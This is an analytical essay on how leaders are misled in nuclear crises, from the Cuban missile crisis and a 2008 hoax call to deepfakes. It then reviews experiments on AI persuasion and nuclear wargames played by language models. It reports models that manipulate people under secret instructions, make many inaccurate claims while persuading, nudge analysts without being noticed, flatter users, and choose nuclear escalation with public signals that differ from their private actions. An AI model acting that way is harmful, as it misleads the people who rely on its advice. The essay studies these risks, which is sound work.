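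Historians usually trace Kennedy's resistance to the Bay of Pigs. In April 1961 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed in Cuba, and Castro's forces defeated them within three days. The CIA had been confident of the plan, the Chiefs had raised too few objections, and Kennedy felt that both had let him down. This plausibly explains part of his resistance, and his question to LeMay sounds like one he had failed to ask in 1961. But it can't explain all of it, because he still favoured bombing on 16 October 1962, eighteen months after the Bay of Pigs. He changed his mind over the next five days because his advisers had time to write down the alternatives and criticise one another's, and he had time to question the man who would lead the raid. If he had been forced to decide on the first day, he would probably have ordered the strike.

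### What none of his advisers knew

LeMay misjudged the danger of an attack, but nobody in Washington knew that there were Soviet nuclear warheads in Cuba. They were there from 4 October to 1 December, and US intelligence never detected them during that time, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). Some were for short-range weapons that could have hit an invading army. The plan that Moscow approved in June included 80 nuclear cruise missiles with a range of 111 miles. In September Khrushchev added twelve launchers for Luna battlefield rockets, with a warhead for each, and six bombs for aircraft, the National Security Archive has found. On 24 October he hinted at the nuclear threat to the American naval base at Guantánamo in a conversation with William Knox, the president of Westinghouse, whose note of the meeting survives.

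Accounts at a 1992 conference of veterans in Havana suggested that General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, could decide alone whether to use tactical nuclear weapons against an American landing, and the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported this. Castro said at the conference that he would have approved. The historical article *Warsaw Pact* disputes that Pliyev had this authority. It says the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, considered letting Pliyev use tactical missiles if he lost contact with Moscow. Malinovsky's staff prepared the order on 8 September 1962, but he declined to sign it, and the warheads stayed in separate storage. The National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* quotes the officer who commanded the nuclear forces in Cuba, who later wrote that "only madmen" would start a war with such weapons.

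The unsigned order is the better evidence on what Pliyev was allowed to do, but it is less useful for judging what his officers would have done under bombardment, with the warheads within driving distance and communications with Moscow cut. The National Security Archive concludes that they would have fired on the landing force.

Kennedy's choice turned out well even though his information was incomplete. Even an honest adviser who knew every American secret would have understated the danger of an invasion. The blockade protected Kennedy because it left him room to be wrong. He could tighten or lift it the next day, but he could not have taken back a bombing raid.

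### The call to President Zardari

On 26 November 2008 gunmen from Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan, attacked hotels, a railway station and a Jewish centre in Mumbai, killing 172 people over three days. Late on the 28th, a man who said he was Pranab Mukherjee, India's foreign minister, telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened military action unless Pakistan moved against the organisers.

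The Pakistani newspaper Dawn first reported the call a week later. Zardari's staff were supposed to take down the caller's number and message, consult the foreign ministry and the embassy, and call back. Because of the tension, they skipped these steps and put the caller through. The prime minister returned to Islamabad, fighters patrolled over the capital with live ammunition, and the air force stayed on its highest alert for nearly 24 hours. A senior official told Dawn that war might not have been imminent but that it was "not possible to take any chances", an early form of the reasoning that leads to pre-emption.

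The alert is fairly well supported. Dawn relied on unnamed sources, but a diplomat who knew of the calls confirmed the report to Reuters. No account mentions a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear forces. India and Pakistan dispute who called. Pakistan's information minister, Sherry Rehman, insisted that officials had verified the call and that it came from an official number at India's foreign ministry. Mukherjee said he had made no such call and had first heard of it from "third countries", as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008) reported.

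Indian officials gave conflicting accounts of the call. American cables released by WikiLeaks and described in The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari* report that an Indian diplomat told the US embassy on 1 December that Mukherjee had phoned Zardari. India's national security adviser denied it the same day, and two days later the diplomat withdrew her statement. The American ambassador, David Mulford, concluded that there had been no such call. He suspected that she had seen talking points prepared in case Zardari phoned India and had assumed that the two men spoke.

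A year later, investigators gave Dawn an explanation for the Indian number. *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* reports their claim that the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, who was in a Pakistani prison for the murder of the journalist Daniel Pearl and had a smuggled mobile phone with a British SIM card. By their account, he first rang Mukherjee's office pretending to be Zardari. The staff said the minister would call back and began to check, and they said this check was the call that Pakistan logged from the Indian ministry. If so, India's precaution produced the evidence that convinced Pakistan the threat was real. In the same account, Sheikh also got through to the army chief. The Pakistani army's spokesman didn't believe the story, and nobody has confirmed it independently.

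Condoleezza Rice, then US secretary of state, gave yet another account in her memoir. NDTV's *Post 26/11, Condoleezza panicked when she couldn't reach Pranab* quotes the passage, in which Mukherjee told her that Pakistan's foreign minister had misread a stern conversation between the two men. "I said they were leaving us no choice but to go to war," he said. According to Dawn, Mukherjee had described that conversation to her as cordial, and the Pakistani minister publicly agreed. Both stories may be partly true. A government whose foreign minister had just had a hard conversation would find a threatening call easier to believe.

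American officials did most to correct the mistake. Rice tried several times to reach Mukherjee and began to fear that he was avoiding her because India was preparing for war. He called back from his constituency, where he was campaigning, and asked whether he would be away from Delhi if a war were about to start. His absence was better evidence than a denial, because a minister planning an attack would probably not have been out campaigning. The hoax caller had also tried to reach Rice, but her staff's checks stopped him.

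Zardari did not accept the correction that weekend. On 30 November, India's envoy in Islamabad asked Karan Thapar, an Indian television interviewer who knew Zardari, to assure him personally that Mukherjee had not called. Thapar recounts the answer in Dawn's *WikiLeaks and me* (2011). "No, Karan, it wasn't a hoax," Zardari said, citing the number his staff had noted, but he called it a closed chapter. By then the alarm had ended because India had visibly done nothing, even though Zardari still believed the call was real.

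*The Unfinished Crisis* (Nayak and Krepon, 2012), based on interviews with American officials, reports that most thought the crisis after the 2008 Mumbai attacks was less dangerous than those of 1999 and 2001–02, though they worried that Pakistan might pre-empt a limited Indian attack. Condoleezza Rice, national security adviser during the 2001–02 crisis, writes that in December 2001 the CIA told the White House that war was unavoidable, while the Pentagon concluded otherwise. DNA's *After 2001 Parliament attack India deployed nuclear missiles on border* reports that she thought the CIA's view was probably the one that Pakistan held and wanted the Americans to share. India and Pakistan mobilised but did not go to war.

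### A false headline in 2016

On 20 December 2016 the website AWD News published a story with a headline claiming that Israel's defence minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan "with a nuclear attack" if it sent troops to Syria. Three days later Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too" (Geo News, 2016). The story attributed the threat to Moshe Yaalon, who had left office that May, and Dawn noted that its first paragraph contradicted its headline. The day after Asif's tweet, Israel's defence ministry tweeted that Yaalon had never made the threat (TRT World, *Pakistani defence minister falls victim to fake news*, 2016).

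Asif had plenty of time to call his own foreign ministry, which would have settled the matter. Other Pakistani officials criticised him for consulting nobody, according to The Times of Israel's *Pakistani officials chide defense minister for Israel nuclear threat*. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, uses the episode in *Fake News, Real Consequences* to show that decision-makers can fall for false reports as easily as the public. That is a fair point, but Asif's tweet was not an order, there are no reports of any military movement, and he made his mistake in public, where Israel could correct it within a day. The 2008 threat came over a private line, and India had to learn of it from other governments.

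### Deepfakes and cloned voices

Sheikh, if it was him, had only his own voice. Software can now produce deepfakes, which imitate a particular person's face or speech. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender appeared on the website of the news channel Ukraine 24 and spread on social media. Brookings' *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (2023) describes how his office immediately disowned the video and pointed out that it had warned of such a fake before the war. The fake failed because its audience was expecting it and Zelensky could go on camera himself.

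In 2025 someone imitated the voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, to try to get his counterparts to share information, according to the Lowy Institute's *Deepfakes and nuclear weapons*. According to press reports that July, based on a State Department cable, the impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. Officials said the attempts failed. People judge without thinking whether a caller sounds right, and a cloned voice passes that check. Calling back on a known number, the step Zardari's staff skipped, still reaches the real minister however good the imitation is.

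Governments can also spread falsehoods themselves. In October 2022 Russia's defence minister telephoned his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts to claim that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Polina Sinovets argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that Vladimir Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation in this campaign, and that it risked war between NATO and Russia. The American, British and French governments jointly rejected the claim within a day, and Ukraine invited international inspectors, who found no sign of such a bomb. The same issue of the Bulletin carries three fictional scenarios by Herbert Lin in which AI corrupts intelligence and garbles signals between nuclear powers.

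The fullest argument that a fake could reach an American president is in Dumbacher's *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025), a Foreign Affairs essay that the news site Dnes.bg carried in Bulgarian. Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that the president alone can order a nuclear strike and would have only a few minutes to decide after a warning. Officials would try to confirm the attack from every source they had, including foreign news and social media, and would choose what to pass on to him, so a fake could be among what they passed on. It could also reach him directly, since Donald Trump sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them. Dumbacher imagines a leader who has watched a fake and then mistakes a Russian missile test for the start of an attack. She wants AI kept out of nuclear early warning and participants in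 emergency conferences to consider only verified data.

A fake video cannot make a radar show missiles, so it would have to change how a leader interprets what the radar shows. By the rough arithmetic of the previous section, a leader who puts the chance of attack at 5% and would strike at 60% needs evidence that is about 28 times as likely if an attack is coming as if it isn't. A video that anybody could have made is much weaker evidence than that. If he already puts the chance at 40%, evidence that is a little over twice as likely is enough. Deepfakes should therefore worry us most in crises that are already bad, and Dumbacher's scenario is more convincing for a night like 28 November 2008 than for an ordinary one.

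### How far the cases carry

These cases are good evidence that leaders are easy to mislead for a few hours. Suspicion, time and a second channel did not always correct the mistake.

Suspicion helped Kennedy resist LeMay's advice. But suspicion of refugees and agents also kept the missiles out of the CIA's publications, and Zardari doubted a true denial. As fakes improve, leaders will have better reasons to doubt real reassurances as well as false threats.

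Having time to deliberate helped Kennedy but not Asif. Soviet intelligence spent years in the early 1980s watching for signs of a nuclear attack, under a programme called RYAN, and grew more alarmed. A second channel is useful only if it doesn't draw on the same source as the first. Rice's complaint about the CIA in 2001 was that it did.

In other cases, leaders acted on the error. On 4 August 1964 American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported that North Vietnamese boats were attacking them. Within hours the commander on the scene cabled that many of the reports looked doubtful and suggested a full evaluation before any further action. President Johnson ordered air strikes that day. Historians now agree that no attack took place, and the National Security Agency's own historian later concluded that its officers had passed on the few intercepts that seemed to confirm one and left out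 most of the rest. Johnson had a second channel and a timely warning, but they did not prevent the strikes. North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons, so he also had much less to fear from being wrong than a leader in a nuclear crisis would.

We cannot tell from the historical record how often leaders are misled in nuclear crises, or how often someone corrects the error. If an error had led to nuclear war, we would not be reading about it. Mistakes that an aide catches within minutes seldom reach the archives, and China and North Korea publish almost nothing about either kind of error.

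This history may overstate how much the corrections helped. McNamara, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis, later challenged the idea of crisis management and argued for preventing crises instead, according to the CWIHP Bulletin (2024). Nayak and Krepon call the American handling of the 2008 Mumbai crisis exemplary, but think it worked largely because India's leaders did not want to risk a war. If they had wanted one, Rice's call would have changed little.

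The impostors behind the hoax call and the deepfakes were outsiders with no control over the number a careful official would ring to check. But an AI model that a government had installed to summarise its cables would be part of the checking, so an aide who doubted its account of a threatening message might well ask the same system about it.

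## Experiments on AI persuasion in conversation

An aide who doubts an AI system's claim can debate it with the system. Several research teams have measured how much conversations like this change people's minds. Nearly all their participants were members of the public discussing domestic politics, so the results may not hold for a president.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders. Most of the researchers were at Oxford University or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of their four experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. Software then matched the participant with an AI or a human, who argued for the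 statement by text message, typically for about 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. After the conversation, participants rated the statement again.

Ratings can change for reasons unrelated to the argument, such as thinking about the question for longer. Some participants therefore talked to ChatGPT about a non-political topic, as an active control (a comparison group that also has a conversation, but not a persuasive one). The researchers report a persuader's effect as the difference between the two groups' final ratings, adjusted for their initial ratings. An effect of 10 percentage points means that people ended up an average of 10 points higher on the scale than they would have after the non-political conversation. That average could mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that one person in five moved 50 and the rest didn't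 move.

The AI beat every group of humans. Figures are in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI's own effect was therefore about 13 points. The tournament performers were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people who competed over four rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and none was larger than the AI's average effect.

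Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance. Measured within each experiment instead of across all three, the AI's lead over the debaters shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1.

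### Speed and volume

Debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To test whether this difference explained the AI's lead, the researchers ran a version that waited about 92 seconds before replying and kept its messages to about 55 words. This version tied the coached debaters exactly, with a margin of error under two points.

The restricted AI also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims persuaded more. Once the researchers allowed for the number of claims, there was no clear difference between human and AI persuaders. They do not know why the number matters. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People may also take a long list as a sign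 of a strong case. The restriction changed speed and length together, so nobody can tell from this experiment which mattered more.

An AI that gives slow, brief replies could still do harm. It moved people by nearly 10 points, as much as debating champions with weeks of preparation did, and a government can put the same model in every office.

Newer models differ in how well they persuade. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people who sided with the chatbot by about 19 points, GPT-5 by 16, Gemini 3 by 15 and Grok 4 by 12. These figures count people who changed sides, so they are not comparable with the ratings above. The models in the first experiment also beat real campaign advertisements, but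 the advertisements lasted 30 to 60 seconds, and the extra time in a seven-turn conversation may explain part of the difference.

Chen and colleagues also cast some doubt on the role of information. Telling models to argue from facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from about 20 points to 11. Models did not change opinions more when they cited more sources and numbers, but they did when they urged the person to do something. Models that hedged and admitted trade-offs persuaded less. The results on citing, urging and hedging are correlations, since the researchers did not assign these styles at random. Hackenburg's team did assign the speed limit at random, so their evidence that volume matters is stronger, but it doesn't follow that every model becomes more persuasive when told to use facts. The hedging result is a problem for intelligence work, where analysts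 have to state their doubts to give an honest estimate.

### The cost in accuracy

In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They rated the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims using software they had checked against professional fact-checkers.

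The most persuasive instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which produced effects 27% larger than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. But under this instruction, only 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also had a second model choose the reply most likely to persuade from a dozen or more drafts. With open models, which anyone can download, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by about 16 points, with the model making 22 claims per conversation, nearly a third of them inaccurate.

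The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims. This suggests there is less reason to make a model lie, but listeners hear the false claims either way. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and whether participants felt that their partner had lied.

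Checking facts would also miss some of the problem. Before the 2024 US election, another team had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that "arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". In a nuclear crisis, an adviser could mislead a leader by leaving out the enemy's submarines, even if everything the adviser said was accurate.

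In the 2025 experiments, giving the models information about each participant added less than half a point to their persuasive effect on average. This gives less support to the common fear that an AI will find each person's weak spot. The information was the participant's initial opinion, a short explanation of it and, in some versions, facts such as age and political party. A model could learn much more from months of private conversations with an official, so the result is only weak evidence about that case.

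In the same experiments, some participants read a 200-word message from the AI instead of talking to it. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive, so the written message had about two-thirds of the effect. A president who only reads an AI-drafted summary may be only somewhat less exposed than the deputy who chats with the model. *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes a contrary result from another team, which found that neither tailored messages nor long conversations did better than a single basic argument. The two teams agree about tailoring, but on conversation the first team's evidence, from nearly 77,000 people, is harder to set aside.

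### Opinions and actions

Changing a leader's mind does not necessarily change what he does. In the fourth of their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured what people did with their own money after a conversation. Participants talked about the charity Save the Children with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. They then chose how much of a £1 bonus to donate. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

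The AI was better both at changing opinions and at raising donations. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI's effect on opinions is a good guide to its effect on actions. An AI tried to persuade 14,779 British adults to sign a real petition, which required entering their name and email address on a website. One of the petitions, from the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, was titled "Stop the risk of nuclear war". In the second of two experiments, conversations with the AI raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

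The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few versions to compare, a true correlation of about 0.5 could have produced either figure. The eight strategies also won similar numbers of signatures, which left little variation to explain.

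The more convincing evidence is that supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for winning signatures, where it added 16.2 points. Letting the model choose from a mixture of strategies won the most signatures, adding 23.7 points. Getting people to decide when, where and how they would act added 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments added 20.6.

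The two effects also appeared mostly in different people. The AI changed opinions mainly among those who had not supported the petition, while most of the extra signatures came from those who already supported it.

A forecaster therefore cannot use the 13-point effect on opinions to work out how many more people would act, let alone whether one president would. In the strike-threshold model, a leader acts as soon as he believes an attack is likely enough, but these experiments suggest that acting is partly a separate step. An AI could raise a reluctant leader's estimate of the danger without getting him to order a strike. A leader who already leans towards a strike may be easier to persuade to act, because an adviser only has to get him to settle the details. On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, when Kennedy still favoured bombing, an adviser who asked him to set the hour of the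 raid might have had more effect than one who gave him another argument for it.

Applying results from petitions to nuclear crises is an extrapolation, since signing a petition takes a minute and puts no lives at risk. People may need far more persuading before a grave act than a trivial one, and they may resist being hurried into it. Still, a test that measured only whether an AI changed officials' opinions could miss cases where it pushed them to act on opinions they already held.

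### Hidden aims and warnings

In most of these experiments the AI argued openly for its side, but Google DeepMind tested an AI with a hidden goal. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and had them consider a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some read cards that favoured one side. Others talked to one of two versions of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, both with secret instructions to steer them towards one option. One version was also told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and false urgency, while the other was told not to deceive anyone.

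On public policy, the version told to manipulate used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies, and the other version in 8.8%. Both did better than the cards, with no detectable difference between them. On investments, the manipulative version was better only at strengthening preferences that people already had. On supplements, it changed more people's minds than the other version. How often the AI used manipulative tactics was thus a poor guide to how many people it swayed. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reports a similar result from a trial with 233 people. An AI that only had a hidden aim was about as effective as one that also used established psychological techniques, though a trial of that size could easily miss a moderate difference.

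Screening an AI adviser's messages for threats and false deadlines might miss an adviser that calmly argues for the option it was instructed to promote. Akbulut and colleagues found that results in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States, so the mostly British and American evidence may be a poor guide to how an Indian prime minister would respond.

People become harder to persuade if they suspect the source. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans each discuss one of their own economic misconceptions with ChatGPT. Some first read a warning that the model was biased against their political party. Among those who saw the strongest warning, the conversation changed opinions 28% less, and 22% of people reversed their view instead of 34%. They also wrote more and argued back more. A vaguer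 message, saying that AI models have biases which their makers try to correct, reduced persuasion less.

The warning reduced the model's persuasive effect by casting it as a political opponent, but most of the effect remained. A leader is unlikely to see a system that his own government has bought and approved as a political opponent. He would probably get only a vague warning, such as a line on the screen saying that the system can make mistakes.

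### Professional analysts

Only one of these experiments tested people whose job resembles that of a leader's staff. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave 50 professional analysts an AI assistant and a statistical task. They had to judge whether an advisory programme for members of a fictional farmers' cooperative was working, and whether to expand it. UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases* and Obozrevatel's fuller Russian-language report, *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, describe the results.

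Each analyst made four choices between two defensible methods, such as which measure of productivity to use, before reaching a recommendation. A coin toss decided which method the assistant would favour for each choice, and the analysts did not know this. The assistant had instructions to argue well, not to distort the data, and to give way if the evidence favoured the other method. The analysts agreed with it 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if it had made no difference.

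Analysts who had a view before they consulted the assistant switched in 60% of cases when it disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed. Of all the analysts, 77% used its arguments at least once to explain their decisions, sometimes word for word, but only 15% named it as the source. Just over half felt that the final recommendation was more their own than the AI's, but the assistant had swayed them about as much as it had swayed the others.

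The assistant had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts supported expansion, compared with 36% when it opposed expansion. With only 50 analysts, the gap could be due to chance. By then the analysts had their own results and a target for the improvement the programme should achieve, which the researchers think limited the assistant's influence. But the analysts' earlier choices had helped to produce those results.

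Both methods were reasonable in each case, so the analysts were not making mistakes when they followed the assistant. Intelligence analysts often face similar choices, such as whether to compare a launcher movement with last week or with the same week last year, and how much weight to give an agent who has been wrong before. An AI that nudged several such choices in the same direction could change the estimate in a report that carries a human's name, without making any false statements.

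Anthropic studied its own product, on one task, with assistants it had set up to push harder than they normally would. The researchers warn against assuming the same influence in ordinary work. The experiment still comes closest to the situation of a leader's staff, and it gives no reason to think that professional training offers much protection.

### What changes when the listener is a leader

Some observers doubt that laboratory results are a good guide to persuasion elsewhere. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI out-persuades human experts in experiments but sees no sign that it does so outside them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks AI probably lacks this advantage outside the lab. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that turning this ability into real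 influence may be hard.

One likely reason is that researchers pay people to talk to the AI, while elsewhere most people ignore it. A Democratic consulting firm told CBS News for *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that it had sent over 3 million text messages and started about 35,000 conversations, or roughly one for every 86 messages. Such a low response rate is a serious obstacle for a campaign trying to reach voters, but it hardly applies to an official who opens a chat window to get help.

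Other differences favour the leader. The participants were discussing policies on which many had no settled view, while a president may have held opinions about an adversary for decades. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. These figures don't show how knowledge changed the AI's total effect. The lead was smaller still among people who already agreed with the statement, though their agreement also had less room to increase. Long experience may help a leader less in a crisis, when he needs to know what has happened in the past six hours and may depend on his sources as much as anyone else.

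Participants also talked to only one persuader before answering, whereas a leader hears from people who disagree with each other. Kennedy heard from LeMay's opponents as well as from LeMay. No one has tested whether an AI's advantage would last through an hour of argument among human advisers. It might shrink a good deal, unless the advisers had all prepared with the same AI.

The persuaders in these experiments were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade. The researchers note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, so an AI that is more persuasive than a stranger might not be more persuasive than a national security adviser who has worked with a leader for ten years. But a leader who consults an AI every night may come to trust it, and models tend to flatter their users, a tendency called sycophancy.

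The AI's main strength, volume, depends on the other person having time to read. Six replies of 294 words come to almost 1,800 words, more than a president could sensibly read with ten minutes to decide on a launch. If the AI spoke aloud, it would also lose much of its speed, since people cannot take in 300 words in a second. The AI's advantage in conversation therefore matters mainly in slower crises.

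Secrecy makes an AI's false claims harder to check. Anyone can look up a doubtful claim about British housing, but a leader told that three submarines left port overnight has no public source to consult, because only a handful of people have seen the evidence. Participants failed to notice false claims even about public matters, so there is little reason to expect a leader to notice them about secret ones.

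Nuclear crises are also short, so a leader may have to decide before the AI's effect fades. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 of the participants rated the same statements again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. Researchers have not measured how much remains after three days, but it is probably more than that, and a leader who ordered a strike on the third day could not undo it once the effect faded. A leader could also return to the AI every evening. Researchers don't yet know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future work.

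It is unclear whether the stakes of a nuclear crisis would make people easier or harder to persuade. A person deciding about millions of lives might examine every claim far more carefully than someone answering a survey, but fear and lack of sleep could make them less careful. Researchers cannot ethically create real danger of this kind, and the largest stake in these experiments was a few pounds.

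Even if these results applied perfectly to leaders, the meaning of a 13-point shift would be unclear, because a rating of agreement is not a probability. If an AI did raise a leader's estimate of the probability of an attack by 13 points, it could take him from 5% to 18%, well short of the 60% threshold in the earlier example, or from 50% to 63%, just past it. Averages also hide how individuals respond. Among participants who had opposed a statement, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans. Neither a leader's staff nor the researchers could know in advance whether he would be one of those who switched.

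A leader without an AI adviser would still have human advisers trying to persuade him. The fairer measure of the danger AI adds is therefore its lead over skilled humans, about five points in these experiments, rather than its whole effect. This assumes that the AI replaces a human adviser who would have argued just as hard for the same side. If the AI argues for something that no human adviser would have proposed, its whole effect counts as added danger.

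## What AI models recommend in a crisis and whether people follow

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI which side to argue for. An AI adviser in a real crisis might have no such instruction. Its effect would then depend on what it recommends on its own and whether the people it advises follow the recommendation. Researchers have mostly studied these separately. Some have recorded what models chose in simulated nuclear crises with no human participants. Others have given people machine advice, usually from an invented system, and counted how often they followed it.

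### Models as leaders

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had models play the leaders of invented countries in wargames. Most of the models escalated, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The researchers found no reliable pattern in when the models escalated. The same year Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China, though that game had no nuclear options. Newer models have long since replaced the ones both teams tested.

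*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) describes a more detailed simulation, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

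Each turn, the model first assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own abilities, then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it chose a public signal of what it intended and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides chose at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender, through diplomatic protest and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw a description of each action but no number showing how severe it was.

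In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached what Payne calls tactical use, meaning a nuclear strike on a military target or any option higher on the menu. In 16, at least one side reached the level of threatening the enemy's major cities. The table shows how often each model got that far, as a share of the 14 sides it played, including both sides of its game against itself.

| Model | Reached tactical use | Reached threats against cities | Reached full-scale nuclear war |
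|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The figures for tactical use may be slightly too high, because a model that only threatened cities also counted as having passed that level. Payne notes three such threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

The results in the last column partly reflect accidents built into the simulation. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the software would replace it with one that was one to three steps more severe, and only the side that had the accident knew about it. GPT-5.2 reached full-scale war twice, both times by accident, after choosing a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other. Only Gemini deliberately chose full-scale war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2's restraint made little difference to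 the outcome, and an adviser who recommends stopping just short of full-scale war still risks causing one by accident.

No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they chose 6.9% of the time. In 268 cases where a model made a nuclear move, the opponent reduced its level of escalation only a quarter of the time. These opponents were also models, but if human leaders reacted the same way, a recommendation to make a nuclear threat on the grounds that the enemy would back down would usually be wrong.

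### The effect of deadlines

In nine of the games, the models were told only that play would stop after 40 turns. In the other twelve, the prompt set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side holding more territory at the deadline won. GPT-5.2's play differed the most between the two setups. It reached tactical nuclear use for one of the six sides it played without a deadline, and for all eight it played with one. Against the other models, it lost every game without a deadline and won six of eight with one.

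The other models did not predict this. In two of the deadline games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint on the final turn and predicted that it would hold back again. GPT-5.2 then chose a campaign of tactical strikes in one game and a final warning in the other, and the accident rule turned both choices into full-scale war. A government that had tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without a deadline would also have wrongly expected restraint from its own adviser.

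Payne suggests that OpenAI's training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, taught GPT-5.2 to avoid aggressive answers, and that the prospect of certain defeat overrode that training. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. The effect of the deadline is also hard to separate from the effect of the scenario, because the games with deadlines had higher stakes. They involved an imminent attack, the overthrow of the government, a military standoff and a winner-takes-all race for minerals.

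### What the game rewarded

The rules of the simulation favoured escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game outright. The rules counted lost territory and forces but not civilian deaths. A model that kept escalating was therefore playing well, and GPT-5.2's defeats in the games without deadlines resulted from its restraint. The rules are also a simpler explanation for the unused concessions than a deep reluctance to give way.

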